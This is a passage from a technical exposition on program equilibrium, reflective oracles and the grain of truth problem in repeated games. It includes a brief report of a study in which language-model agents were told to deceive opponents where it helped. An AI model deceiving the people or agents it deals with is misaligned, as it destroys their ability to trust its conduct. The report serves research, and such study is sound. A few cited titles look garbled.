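Readable code makes cooperation possible, but two DefectBots are still an equilibrium. This equilibrium is arguably easy to leave, because a player facing a DefectBot loses nothing by switching from DefectBot to FairBot. Both programs still defect. In a population of only these two programs, FairBots get 2 each when they meet each other, and each program gets 1 in every other match, so any initial share of FairBots will grow.

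Another reply, from *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, is that FairBot and PrudentBot form a strong equilibrium, meaning that the players couldn't do better by switching programs, either alone or together. Two DefectBots don't, because both players would gain if they switched to FairBot together.

These replies work because the prisoner's dilemma has an obvious outcome for the players to agree on. Barasz and colleagues point out that in other games, programs like FairBot turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining. For example, three programs might have to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split. Proofs about each other's code don't determine which split they should choose.

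### Language models as players

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write programs for such games. In the first test, models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the code's comments and replaced its class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the names with meaningless strings.

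*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. This would avoid the search for a proof but remove FairBot's guarantee, because a program that relied on a model's interpretation could cooperate with a defector if that interpretation was wrong.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages, and at each stage the programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

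The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat. In a replicator dynamics estimate of which kinds of agent would survive, a population was stable if none of its agents were deceptive or if all of them were. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

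These results are only weak evidence about program equilibrium. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code, whereas FairBot cooperates in a single round. The agents also did not prove anything about each other's programs.

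## Reflective oracles: consistent answers through randomisation

In matching pennies, at least one player can always do better if both make definite moves, so programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, which always end with a definite move, cannot reach an equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues allow for chance by giving every program access to the same reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs. Unlike a halting oracle, it can answer questions about programs that consult it, because it sometimes answers at random.

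Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* why a stronger oracle of the ordinary kind would not help. If an oracle's answers are fixed, the best general predictor of the programs that use it cannot run on that oracle. A stronger oracle can run the predictor, but it also makes new programs possible, and the best predictor of those needs an even stronger oracle.

### The question and the permitted answers

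The oracle answers yes or no to whether a program *T*, given an input *x*, outputs a symbol *s* with probability above *p*. The program may flip coins and consult the oracle as it runs. The oracle can randomise its answer independently on each call, so repeating a query may give a different answer.

In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, an oracle is reflective if every program and input has a set of numbers *q*<sub>s</sub>, one for each symbol, such that:

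- The numbers add up to 1.
- Each *q*<sub>s</sub> is at least the probability that *T* outputs *s*.
- The oracle always answers yes if *p* is below *q*<sub>s</sub> and always answers no if *p* is above it.

If *p* equals *q*<sub>s</sub> exactly, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

When *T* is certain to halt and output one of the symbols, its output probabilities add up to 1, so each *q*<sub>s</sub> must be the true probability. Otherwise they add up to less than 1, and the oracle assigns the remaining probability to the symbols. Suppose a program shows heads with probability 0.5, shows tails with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. Then *q*<sub>heads</sub> can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, and *q*<sub>tails</sub> is the rest. If *q*<sub>heads</sub> is 0.6, the oracle answers as if the program showed heads 60% of the time and tails 40% of the time. *A Formal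 Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a looser definition, which lets the oracle answer at random for any *p* between 0.5 and 0.8 in this example but covers only programs with two possible outputs.

### A program that asks about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues test the definition on a relative of Contrarian, which asks which output it is more likely to give and then gives the other:

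1. Ask the oracle whether this program shows heads with probability above ½.
2. If the answer is yes, show tails. If it is no, show heads.

Let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then shows heads with probability 1 − *r*. There are three cases.

- If *r* is below ½, the program shows heads with probability above ½, so the oracle must always answer yes. That makes *r* equal to 1, a contradiction.
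- If *r* is above ½, the program shows heads with probability below ½, so the oracle must always answer no. That makes *r* equal to 0, also a contradiction.
- If *r* is ½, the program shows heads with probability exactly ½. The oracle may then answer as it likes, including yes half the time.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question like a fair coin.

The earlier probabilistic version of Contrarian made every forecast wrong because it received the forecast as an exact number and could change its behaviour abruptly at one half. This program has the same jump, but it receives only a yes or a no, and the oracle can randomise its answer at the jump to produce any probability in between. If the program asked about 0.3 instead of ½, it would show heads with probability 0.3, and the oracle would answer yes to 70% of its calls. The self-referential sentence *W* had a probability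 of 0.3 for much the same reason.

Another program could query the oracle about this one at different thresholds. It would always get yes at 0.49 and no at 0.51, and it could narrow the range arbitrarily far. But no finite number of queries would establish that the probability is exactly ½, which is the information a successful contrarian would need.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The right answers depend on what the programs do, and what the programs do depends on the answers. The existence proof therefore looks for a fixed point, a complete set of answers that stays correct when every program uses it. Fallenstein and colleagues begin with two infinite tables of guesses. The answer table gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The output table gives, for each program at each stage of its run, the probability that it will show heads. (For simplicity, heads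 and tails are the only outputs.) They then revise both tables by these rules:

- An entry in the answer table becomes 1 if the output table's figure for that program is above *p*, and 0 if the figure is below *p*. If the two are equal, the new entry can be any number from 0 to 1.
- An entry in the output table comes from looking one step ahead. A program that halts with heads gets 1, and one that halts with tails gets 0. A program about to take an ordinary step gets the figure for its next stage. A program about to flip a coin or consult the oracle gets the average of the figures for its two possible next stages, weighted by how likely each is.

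Because some entries can be any number, a pair of tables may have many permitted revisions. If a pair is one of its own permitted revisions, its answers agree with the outputs they produce, and the answer table is a reflective oracle.

The theorem that supplies such a pair is Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. It has three conditions:

1. The set of all pairs of tables must contain the averages of its members and must be compact, which means roughly that no sequence of pairs can avoid coming ever closer to some pair in the set. Both are true because every entry is a number from 0 to 1.
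2. Every pair must have at least one permitted revision, and its permitted revisions must include all their own averages and limits. This holds because each entry either has a single permitted value or can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. If a sequence of pairs approaches a limit, and a sequence of their revisions does too, the second limit must be a permitted revision of the first.

The third condition explains why the oracle must be allowed to give any answer at equality. Suppose that along the sequence, a program's figure falls towards *p* but always stays above it. The revised answers are all 1, so their limit is 1. In the limit the figure equals *p*, where any answer is permitted, including 1. If the rules required the answer 0 at equality, the condition would fail. The output table satisfies the condition because averages vary continuously.

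The proof also shows why the oracle can freely assign the probability lost when a program never halts. If a program is stuck in a loop, the probability assigned to its current stage comes from the next stage, which is the same stage, so any value is consistent.

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, but Fallenstein and colleagues have a more constructive proof for limited cases. For *n* queries about programs that ask only those same queries and make at most *B* calls each, they build a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium of this game supplies the oracle's answers, so any algorithm for finding equilibria can find them. For the program that asks about itself, the game has three players. The first gets ½ for choosing no and the program's probability of heads for choosing yes. The second answers the program's call in place of the oracle, and must say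 yes with the same probability as the first. The third enforces this by playing a variant of matching pennies against the second.

### Finding a probability without running the program

A program can use the oracle to find another program's output probability by binary search. Suppose Bob's program shows heads with probability 0.7, and Ann's program asks about it:

| Is the probability of heads above | Answer | Remaining range |
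|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| **0.75** | No | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| **0.625** | Yes | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| **0.6875** | Yes | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Each question halves the range, so after ten questions it is less than a thousandth wide. If a threshold equals the true probability, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves the true value at one end of the range, and later questions narrow the range towards it.

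Wyeth and colleagues point out that the search needs only a description of Bob's program and never runs it. The endless simulation therefore doesn't begin, even if Bob's program is doing the same search on Ann's. If Bob's program sometimes runs forever, the search finds the probability the oracle assigned to heads after filling the gap. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning among several agents, uses the search for this purpose.

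Ann's program can also imitate Bob's. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and continues the search until it has determined whether the number is below Bob's probability of heads. If it is, Ann's program shows heads; otherwise, it shows tails. This procedure halts with probability 1, even if Bob's program doesn't.

### Choosing an action with one question

An agent could use binary search to estimate the value of each action and then take the better one. But if two actions are equally good, the search can never confirm that they are, and the agent would keep asking the oracle questions forever. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by having the agent ask a single question.

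In their example, an agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two payoffs can be *u*₀ = 1 and *u*₁ = 0.75. The agent has a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1) / 2.

The comparison program outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. Here the probability is 0.375, so when the agent asks the oracle whether it is above ½, the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. If the actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly ½ and the oracle's answer might be random, but the agent would lose nothing by following it. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new action with the best one so far.

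The comparison program gets the payoff for each action by simulating the agent's world with that action substituted for the agent's decision. That world may contain other agents of the same kind, but each of them decides by making one call to the oracle, so the simulations always finish. If the agent is unsure about its world, the simulation begins by picking one of the agent's hypotheses at random, weighted by probability.

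The agent does not need the list of players that Fallenstein and colleagues disliked in classical game theory, because other players are part of its world.

### Matching pennies with an oracle

Suppose Ann and Bob both choose this way in matching pennies. Let *a* be the probability that Ann shows heads and *b* the probability that Bob does. Ann wins if the coins match, so heads is worth *b* to her and tails is worth 1 − *b*. Her comparison program favours heads with probability

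(*b* − (1 − *b*) + 1) / 2 = *b*.

Her question therefore amounts to "is Bob's probability of heads above ½?", and she shows heads if the answer is yes. Bob wins if the coins differ, so heads is worth 1 − *a* to him and tails is worth *a*. His comparison program favours heads with probability 1 − *a*, so his question amounts to "is Ann's probability of tails above ½?" The equilibrium follows in three steps:

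1. Suppose *b* is above ½. Ann always gets the answer yes, so *a* is 1. Ann's probability of tails is then 0, so Bob always gets no, and *b* is 0. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose *b* is below ½. Ann always gets no, so *a* is 0. Ann's probability of tails is then 1, so Bob always gets yes, and *b* is 1. This is also a contradiction.
3. So *b* is ½. If *a* were above ½, Bob would always get no and *b* would be 0. If *a* were below ½, Bob would always get yes and *b* would be 1. So *a* is ½ too.

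Both players follow the answers they get, so the randomness comes from the oracle and not from a decision by either player. This partly explains why Ann would play fifty-fifty when heads and tails are worth the same to her. She still has no reason to prefer fifty-fifty, but if the oracle answered her question with any other frequency, it would give somebody a wrong answer.

The general theorem is that, for any number of players who choose in this way, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions satisfy the definition. This holds because a player making a best response can randomise only between equally good actions, and the oracle can answer at random only when the comparison is a tie.

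Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are whole numbers or fractions, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. The construction fixes the oracle's answers to the players' own questions at the equilibrium probabilities. These answers satisfy the definition, and the fixed-point proof then shows that consistent answers exist for all other questions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents defect, because defecting raises each one's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. If the maximum payoff is 3, the comparison program favours cooperation with probability ⅓, so the oracle always answers no. Two FairBots would have cooperated. The difference is that these agents follow causal decision theory. Each evaluates its own action while holding the other player's behaviour fixed, so it never considers that the other might respond to what kind of program it is.

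### Approaching the oracle by calculation

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, another version of Contrarian could use it to calculate, instead of asking, how often the oracle would answer yes to a question about Contrarian's own output, and then do the opposite. This version never randomises, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about its output, and that answer would be wrong.

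The next best thing is a limit-computable oracle. For each question, some computation produces a series of guesses that converge on the right probability of a yes, but never announces how close they are. Leike and colleagues proved that such a reflective oracle exists by describing a search for it:

1. Put all the possible queries in a list.
2. At stage *k*, consider tables that give each of the first *k* queries a probability of yes, rounded to a multiple of 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>.
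3. Test a table by running the programs in those queries for *k* steps, using the table to answer their questions. Reject it if the outputs so far contradict an answer. For example, a program may already have shown heads in 60% of its possible runs, when the table has a firm no to "is the probability of heads above ½?"
4. Extend a table that passes by adding the next query and adjusting the earlier entries slightly, by no more than 1/2<sup>*k*+1</sup>. If no extension passes, go back a stage and try a different table.

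The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a true reflective oracle exists. Because the test allows for rounding, a rounded version of that oracle passes at every stage, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can revise its choice there only finitely many times, and every answer eventually stops changing. But no one watching the search can tell whether it has made its last revision.

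Leike and colleagues compare this to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. The user does not know how far off that answer is. The search is also far too slow to be practical, because the first ten queries alone have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible tables.

Even a very fast computer could not reliably predict an equally powerful opponent. Stopping the search at a fixed stage gives an ordinary program, which some contrarian can defeat. A later stage will correct the mistake about that contrarian, but as in Lewis and Richardson's dispute with Scriven, whoever can calculate for longer wins. Limit-computability helps more with describing equilibrium play than with achieving it. Leike and colleagues show that every computable game, including games that last forever, has limit-computable strategies that are best responses to each other, even after moves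 that the players never make.

A reflective oracle may not reveal whether an ordinary program *P* halts. One could ask it whether a program that runs *P* and then shows heads has a probability of heads above ½. If *P* halts, the oracle must answer yes. But if *P* never halts, the oracle may assign the missing probability to heads and also answer yes. Leike and colleagues prove that no other question works for every reflective oracle. If one did, a program could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answers, and the contradiction with Contrarian would return.

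Some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that when a program never halts, an oracle may fill in its missing outputs with any probabilities, including ones that no computation can approach.

### Whose oracle, and which equilibrium

The choice of oracle can matter a lot, as in the coordination game used earlier to illustrate possible worlds. Each player gets 3 if Ann plays *u* and Bob plays *l*, 1 if Ann plays *d* and Bob plays *r*, and nothing otherwise. Both of these rewarded outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, Ann plays *u* and Bob plays *l* with probability ¼ each, and each gets ¾ on average. By the converse theorem, there is a reflective oracle for each equilibrium, so the definition doesn't determine whether the players get 3, 1 or ¾.

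Classical game theory also leaves open which equilibrium is chosen, but it treats that choice as a separate problem, whereas here the choice is implicit in the oracle. The problem can arise even for a single program. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of showing heads is above ½, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails otherwise. Its probability of heads could consistently be 0, ½ or 1.

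Suppose Ann and Bob use different oracles. Hers leads to *u* and *l*, and his leads to *d* and *r*. Ann plays *u*, Bob plays *r*, and both get nothing, although each oracle is accurate about the programs that use it. Different oracles would not cause this problem in matching pennies, because the game has only one equilibrium and any reflective oracle leads to it. So in a game played once, sharing an oracle matters because it amounts to agreeing on an equilibrium in advance.

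Some theorists have tried to narrow the choice of oracle. *mirix stanford report* adapts trembling-hand perfection, a standard test that requires a player's strategy to still make sense if everyone has a tiny chance of acting at random. For oracles, the tremble is a small amount of noise in the answers. The standard test excludes some fragile equilibria. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose *A* and nothing otherwise. "Both choose *B*" is an equilibrium, but the test excludes it because it depends on neither player expecting the other to choose *A* even by accident. In the coordination game, however, the standard test excludes none of the three equilibria.

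*Cooperative oracles introduction* describes a more ambitious proposal, developed jointly with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability is then a fixed point. A cooperative oracle would select the one where both always cooperate, because it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. But the oracle covers every possible program, and for each program with a goal, there is another with the opposite goal. If all these goals counted, every outcome would be Pareto optimal. The proposal therefore counts only the goals of programs that the computation refers to, so an outside program whose goal is for both players to defect has no influence.

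This would select *u* and *l* in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would not help agents who choose best responses, since mutual defection is their only fixed point. It also does not choose between two equilibria when each player prefers a different one.

Fallenstein and colleagues' theory gives special status to the oracle rather than the players, because they assume that a program with access to the agents' oracle can simulate the laws of physics. Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to see what could justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. In defence of the assumption, they argue that people have limited computing power, so any real chain of "she thinks that I think" must stop somewhere, and that people should expect others to have roughly as much computing power as themselves. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how the chain stops, and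 limit-computability makes the model "at least distantly plausible".

This explains why reasoning about others stops, but not why two people should reach the same conclusion. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle may be a suitable assumption for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. This fits the coordination game well, since people who grew up with the same conventions often know which equilibrium to expect. It explains little about strangers, or about rivals who would each benefit from a different convention.

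Their defence is strongest for a single agent that predicts both itself and its surroundings, because then only one reasoner has to use the oracle. The surroundings do not need to use it, as long as some program with access to it could produce the same behaviour. Opponents that are ordinary computable programs meet this condition, but an equally powerful opponent with a different oracle may not.

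## Learning to predict other learners: the grain of truth problem

Players with the same reflective oracle can reach an equilibrium in a single round, because the choice of oracle already determines which equilibrium they play. Most players have to learn about each other through repeated play. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies every day, and each starts with a prior over the other's strategies. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible history of play, so Bob's strategy may itself be a way of learning about Ann.

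### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that this kind of learning can succeed. Its players repeat the same game forever and see every move. Each player knows their own payoffs, updates a prior over the others' strategies by Bayes's rule, and always plays a best response to their current beliefs. If no player's prior rules out what the others do, everyone's forecasts become accurate, and play eventually closely resembles play in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

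The simplest way to meet this condition is for each prior to contain a grain of truth, which means that it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Suppose Bob always shows heads, and Ann's prior gives this strategy a probability of 1%. However many rounds they play, her prior probability for the whole run of heads must be at least 1%. That probability is also the product of the probabilities she gives heads in each round. If she gave heads a probability of 50% or less in seven rounds, the product would be at most 1/128, which is below 1%. She can therefore give heads such a low probability in at most six rounds.

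If Bob randomises, an accurate forecast gives the probabilities of his moves rather than the moves themselves. Ann may also stay wrong forever about how Bob would react to moves she never makes. Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by constructing an equilibrium with nearly the same course of play, in which the players correctly predict those reactions.

The theorem does not show where such priors would come from. If Ann's prior includes Bob's strategy only by luck, the theorem does little to explain why players reach equilibrium.

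### Looking for a class that contains its own best responses

A better explanation would start from a large class of strategies. Each player's prior would give positive probability to every strategy in the class, and each player's best response to that prior would also be in the class. The players would then automatically have a grain of truth. Finding such a class is the grain of truth problem.

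A class with one equilibrium strategy for each player would contain the players' best responses, but it would leave them nothing to learn. The class of all strategies also contains the best responses, but nobody can learn to predict every strategy in it. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) uses a version of Contrarian to show that for every forecasting method, some strategy defeats it.

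The class of computable strategies fails in matching pennies, even though it is countable and a prior can therefore give weight to every strategy in it. Suppose Ann has such a prior and her best response *s* is computable. Assume for now that *s* never randomises.

1. Another program can run *s* on the history so far and show the opposite side. This strategy is computable too, so Ann's prior gives it some weight.
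2. If Bob uses it, Ann loses every round in which she follows *s*.
3. Ann learns to predict Bob, so she eventually becomes almost certain which side he will show next.
4. She could then win by showing that side, so *s* was not a best response.

The argument also covers computable strategies that randomise. If such a strategy is a best response, so is any deterministic strategy that always picks a move the randomising one might have made. A program can find such a move by trying sequences of coin flips until one produces a move, and the argument then applies to that program. So no best response to a prior over all computable strategies is computable.

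Smaller classes usually have the same defect. Nachbar points out that if a class contains the strategies below some standard limit on complexity, such as the number of past rounds they remember, the best response exceeds that limit. Raising the limit also makes the best response more complex.

### Grim triggers

A small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, called grim-trigger strategies, does work. Let *g*<sub>*n*</sub> be the strategy that cooperates until round *n*, or until either player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. The class also includes *g*<sub>∞</sub>, which defects only after the other player has defected.

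Suppose Ann's prior covers only this class. Once someone has defected, she knows that Bob will defect in every later round, so she should do the same. Before that, she only has to decide when to start defecting. Her best response is therefore a grim-trigger strategy, whatever the weights on the values of *n* in her prior.

For example, say Ann is nearly certain that Bob will use *g*<sub>10</sub>. With the payoffs given earlier, she does better by defecting in round 9, where she gets 3 instead of 2, than by waiting for round 10. Defecting in round 8 would gain her 1 but lose her 2 in the next round, so she waits unless she cares less than half as much about the next round as about the current one. Bob, meanwhile, is nearly certain that Ann will use *g*<sub>20</sub>, so he plans to defect in round 19. In round 9 Ann defects and gets 3, while Bob gets nothing. Both were wrong about each other,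 but from round 10 onwards each correctly expects the other to defect forever, which is an equilibrium. With more trusting priors they would have cooperated forever, which is also an equilibrium if they care enough about the future.

Leike and colleagues note that if tit for tat is added to the class, the class no longer always contains a player's best response. A player who has defected against tit for tat can restore cooperation by cooperating again, whereas a grim trigger keeps defecting forever. If Ann has defected and isn't sure which kind of opponent she faces, her best response may be to cooperate once as a test, which neither tit for tat nor any grim trigger would do.

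### Nachbar's impossibility result

Nachbar's draft gives an example of how learning fails when best responses fall outside the class of strategies the players consider possible. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each believe that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or flips a fair coin every round, and they give each of these strategies some probability. One best response for Ann is to show either side in round 1 and then forever repeat the side Bob showed in round 1. One best response for Bob is to show either side in round 1 and then forever show the opposite of Ann's first coin.

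If both play this way, whoever loses round 1 wins every later round. Suppose both start with heads, so Ann wins. She then shows heads forever, and Bob shows tails forever. After round 2, Ann has seen a head and a tail, so she is certain Bob is flipping a fair coin. She remains certain even after a thousand tails in a row, because no other hypothesis in her prior fits what she has seen.

The published version of the paper, Nachbar (1997), proves that in many repeated games, optimising players with sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise the result and its later extension, no class of strategies can have all four of these properties:

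- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other if both use strategies in the class.
- **Caution and symmetry.** If a strategy is in the class, so are simple modifications of it, such as the one that swaps heads and tails.
- **Purity.** For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains one that does not, and that only makes moves to which the original gives more than some fixed probability.
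- **Consistency.** Each player always has a strategy in the class that is at least very nearly a best response.

The result holds for games that meet two conditions. No move is always at least as good as the others, and the most a player can guarantee with a definite move is less than the lowest payoff an opponent can hold the player to. In matching pennies, a definite move guarantees 0, while an opponent who flips a fair coin can hold the player to ½. The grim triggers are not a counterexample, because defecting is always better in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so that game does not meet the first condition.

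The proof generalises the argument about computable strategies. By purity, the class contains a strategy for Ann that never randomises. By caution and symmetry, it also contains a strategy for Bob that beats Ann's in every round. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls Bob's strategy the evil twin of Ann's. By learnability, Ann would come to predict the evil twin and see that she should change her strategy, so her original strategy was not a best response. The 2003 paper also shows that the problem remains even if the players randomise and accept approximately best responses.

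Fictitious play, the best-known model of learning, gives up consistency between what players believe about each other and how they play. In matching pennies, for example, each player assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, estimates it from past rounds, and plays a best response. But both players keep revising their estimates, so neither plays with a fixed probability. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other. The frequencies of heads and tails come to look like equilibrium play, and each player comes to believe that the other is flipping a fair coin, although typically neither ever randomises.

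Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that learnability is too strong a requirement. For play to converge, players only need to be able to learn optimal strategies, not every strategy in the class. This weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games.

### Slightly perturbed payoffs

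In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) take matching pennies and add a small random amount to every payoff once, before the first round. Each player knows only their own payoffs. Foster and Young neither assume that the players are Bayesian nor restrict what the players believe about each other's strategies.

Suppose the players care only about the current round. No pair of definite moves is consistent, so if both players forecast well, at least one of them must be about to randomise. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. Say Ann gets 1 for matching on tails and 1 + *x* for matching on heads, where *x* is the random amount. If she forecasts that Bob will show heads with probability *q*, the two sides are equally good only if

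*q*(1 + *x*) = 1 − *q*.

With a forecast of 0.5, Ann is indifferent only if *x* is exactly 0, and with a forecast of 0.49, only if *x* is exactly 2/49. Bob doesn't know *x*, so Ann's forecast of his behaviour depends only on the history of play. There are countably many histories, so only countably many values of *x* could ever make her indifferent. Since *x* is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it is one of those values is zero. The same is true of Bob, so neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them forecasts badly.

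The proof is harder if the players care about the future, because they may then be indifferent between long plans rather than single moves. Foster and Young show that if both players learned to forecast well, there would be long stretches in which both randomised in every round, and that almost no payoffs allow this. So if the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles near an equilibrium.

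### The oracle-computable strategies

After these results, a large class with a grain of truth seemed hard or impossible to find. Leike and colleagues found one in 2016 by giving the strategies access to a reflective oracle.

One class of strategies starts from all the programs that can flip coins and consult one particular oracle. Each program takes the history of play and produces a move. If a program might run forever, the oracle supplies the missing move, so every program yields a complete strategy. These oracle-computable strategies include all the computable ones.

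Because the oracle supplies a move whenever a program fails to produce one, a player can list the whole class of strategies and place a prior over it without excluding any. With ordinary programs, the player would have to exclude those that sometimes fail, and no program can identify all of them.

Call the listed strategies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, and give them positive weights *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on that add up to 1. Let π(*h*) be the probability that a strategy π makes its own moves in a history *h*, given the other player's moves. The mixture ζ is defined by

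ζ(*h*) = *w*₁π₁(*h*) + *w*₂π₂(*h*) + *w*₃π₃(*h*) + …

A program can calculate ζ, the mixture of all the strategies on the list, to any accuracy by finding each strategy's probabilities with binary search. It can stop partway down the list, once the remaining weights add up to almost nothing. The program uses only coin flips, ordinary calculation and the oracle, so ζ is itself on the list, whereas the class of computable strategies does not contain its own mixture.

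For every strategy π<sub>*i*</sub> in the class, ζ(*h*) is at least *w*<sub>*i*</sub>π<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*). The same inequality, with 1% in place of *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, limited Ann to six bad forecasts. A player who expects an opponent to follow ζ will therefore learn to predict any opponent in the class.

The construction needs an extra step for priors that favour short programs, a common choice in the theory of prediction. Their weights may add up to less than 1, and a program may only be able to approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues deal with this by writing a program that has access to its own code. Let ζ now be that program's strategy after the oracle has filled in any gaps. After a history *h*, the program makes move *a* with probability

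(*w*₁π₁(*ha*) + *w*₂π₂(*ha*) + …) / ζ(*h*),

where *ha* is the history *h* followed by *a*. To find ζ(*h*), it asks the oracle about itself, so it never has to run itself. Filling in gaps can only raise the probability of a move. Multiplying by ζ(*h*) therefore shows that ζ(*ha*) is at least the weighted sum in the brackets, so the new ζ also gives every strategy its weight.

### Convergence when the players know the game

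Suppose Ann and Bob are playing, and each expects the other to follow ζ and plays a best response. Each can choose between two moves by asking the oracle a single question, as in a game played once, so both best responses are oracle-computable. Each player's prior therefore gives weight to the other's actual strategy, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In any repeated game with computable payoffs, play eventually resembles an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

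If Ann and Bob care little about the future, they end up playing matching pennies at close to fifty-fifty. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't randomise, though that response may not be in the class. The randomness again comes from the oracle.

The 2016 paper stated that convergence in known games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, point out that it did not prove this or explicitly construct the class of strategies. The 2016 paper also wrongly required every player to know that the others are Bayesian. The later paper supplies the construction and the proof, and extends the oracle from two symbols to any finite number so that players can have different sets of moves.

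### How the class avoids the impossibility results

The oracle-computable strategies have three of Nachbar's properties but lack purity. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in round *t* about whether program number *t* on the list would show heads with probability above ½, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If program *t* never randomises, this strategy always makes a different move from it in round *t*. So no deterministic strategy in the class can play only moves that this one might make, as purity would require. The strategy is also on the list, so in one round it queries the oracle about itself, and the oracle must then answer yes or no with equal probability.

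Nachbar's proof relied on the player's strategy being pure, which gave the evil twin a definite strategy to beat. In this class, a player's best response may have to randomise, and an opponent gains no advantage by trying to predict a fair coin.

Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason, which is that it requires payoffs from a continuous range, almost all of which no program can compute, while Wyeth and colleagues' theorem covers only computable payoffs. Only countably many payoffs would make a player indifferent. These are a negligible share of a continuous range, but they could include every computable payoff, because there are only countably many of those too. The oracle also affects the players' forecasts through the probabilities it assigns when programs never halt. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this influence is enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

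Excluding uncomputable payoffs is a mild restriction, since any payoff that is a fraction is computable. The reliance on exact ties is more troubling, because a real player could at best approximate the oracle, and an approximation might break the ties that the players need in order to randomise.

### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which neither player knows that the game is matching pennies, or even that there is another player. Each has a dogmatic prior, which assigns high probability to the hypothesis that departing from a certain routine leads to a payoff of 0 forever.

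Suppose Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, and Bob always shows heads. Bob wins a third of the time. He could win every round by showing the opposite of whatever Ann shows, but suppose he believes with probability 90% that any departure from his routine would be punished forever. He then expects to win at most 0.1 per round by departing, compared with about ⅓ by obeying. Nothing he sees while he obeys can change his mind, because the hypotheses with and without the punishment predict the same observations. His prior gives weight to the truth, and he learns to predict everything that happens to him, but he never tests what would happen if he departed.

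In a known game, this can't occur, because Bob knows what each pair of moves pays. In an unknown one, the players need a reason to experiment. Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933, provides one:

1. Pick one hypothesis at random, with the probabilities that the player currently gives them.
2. Act as if it were true for a while.
3. Update the probabilities and pick again.

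Bob assigns a 10% probability to there being no punishment, so sooner or later he picks a hypothesis without punishment and shows tails. He has to act on each hypothesis long enough to cover most of the future he cares about, since a short trial might end before a long plan produced results.

In Leike and colleagues' main theorem, players use Thompson sampling over all the environments that a program with the oracle can produce, where an environment is the game together with all the other players. The theorem shows that in any computable game, the probability that each player is playing very nearly a best response approaches 1. Because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, these strategies can be too. Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior's weights to add up to 1, a condition the earlier paper had treated as unimportant. Without it, the random choice of a hypothesis may fail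 to produce one.

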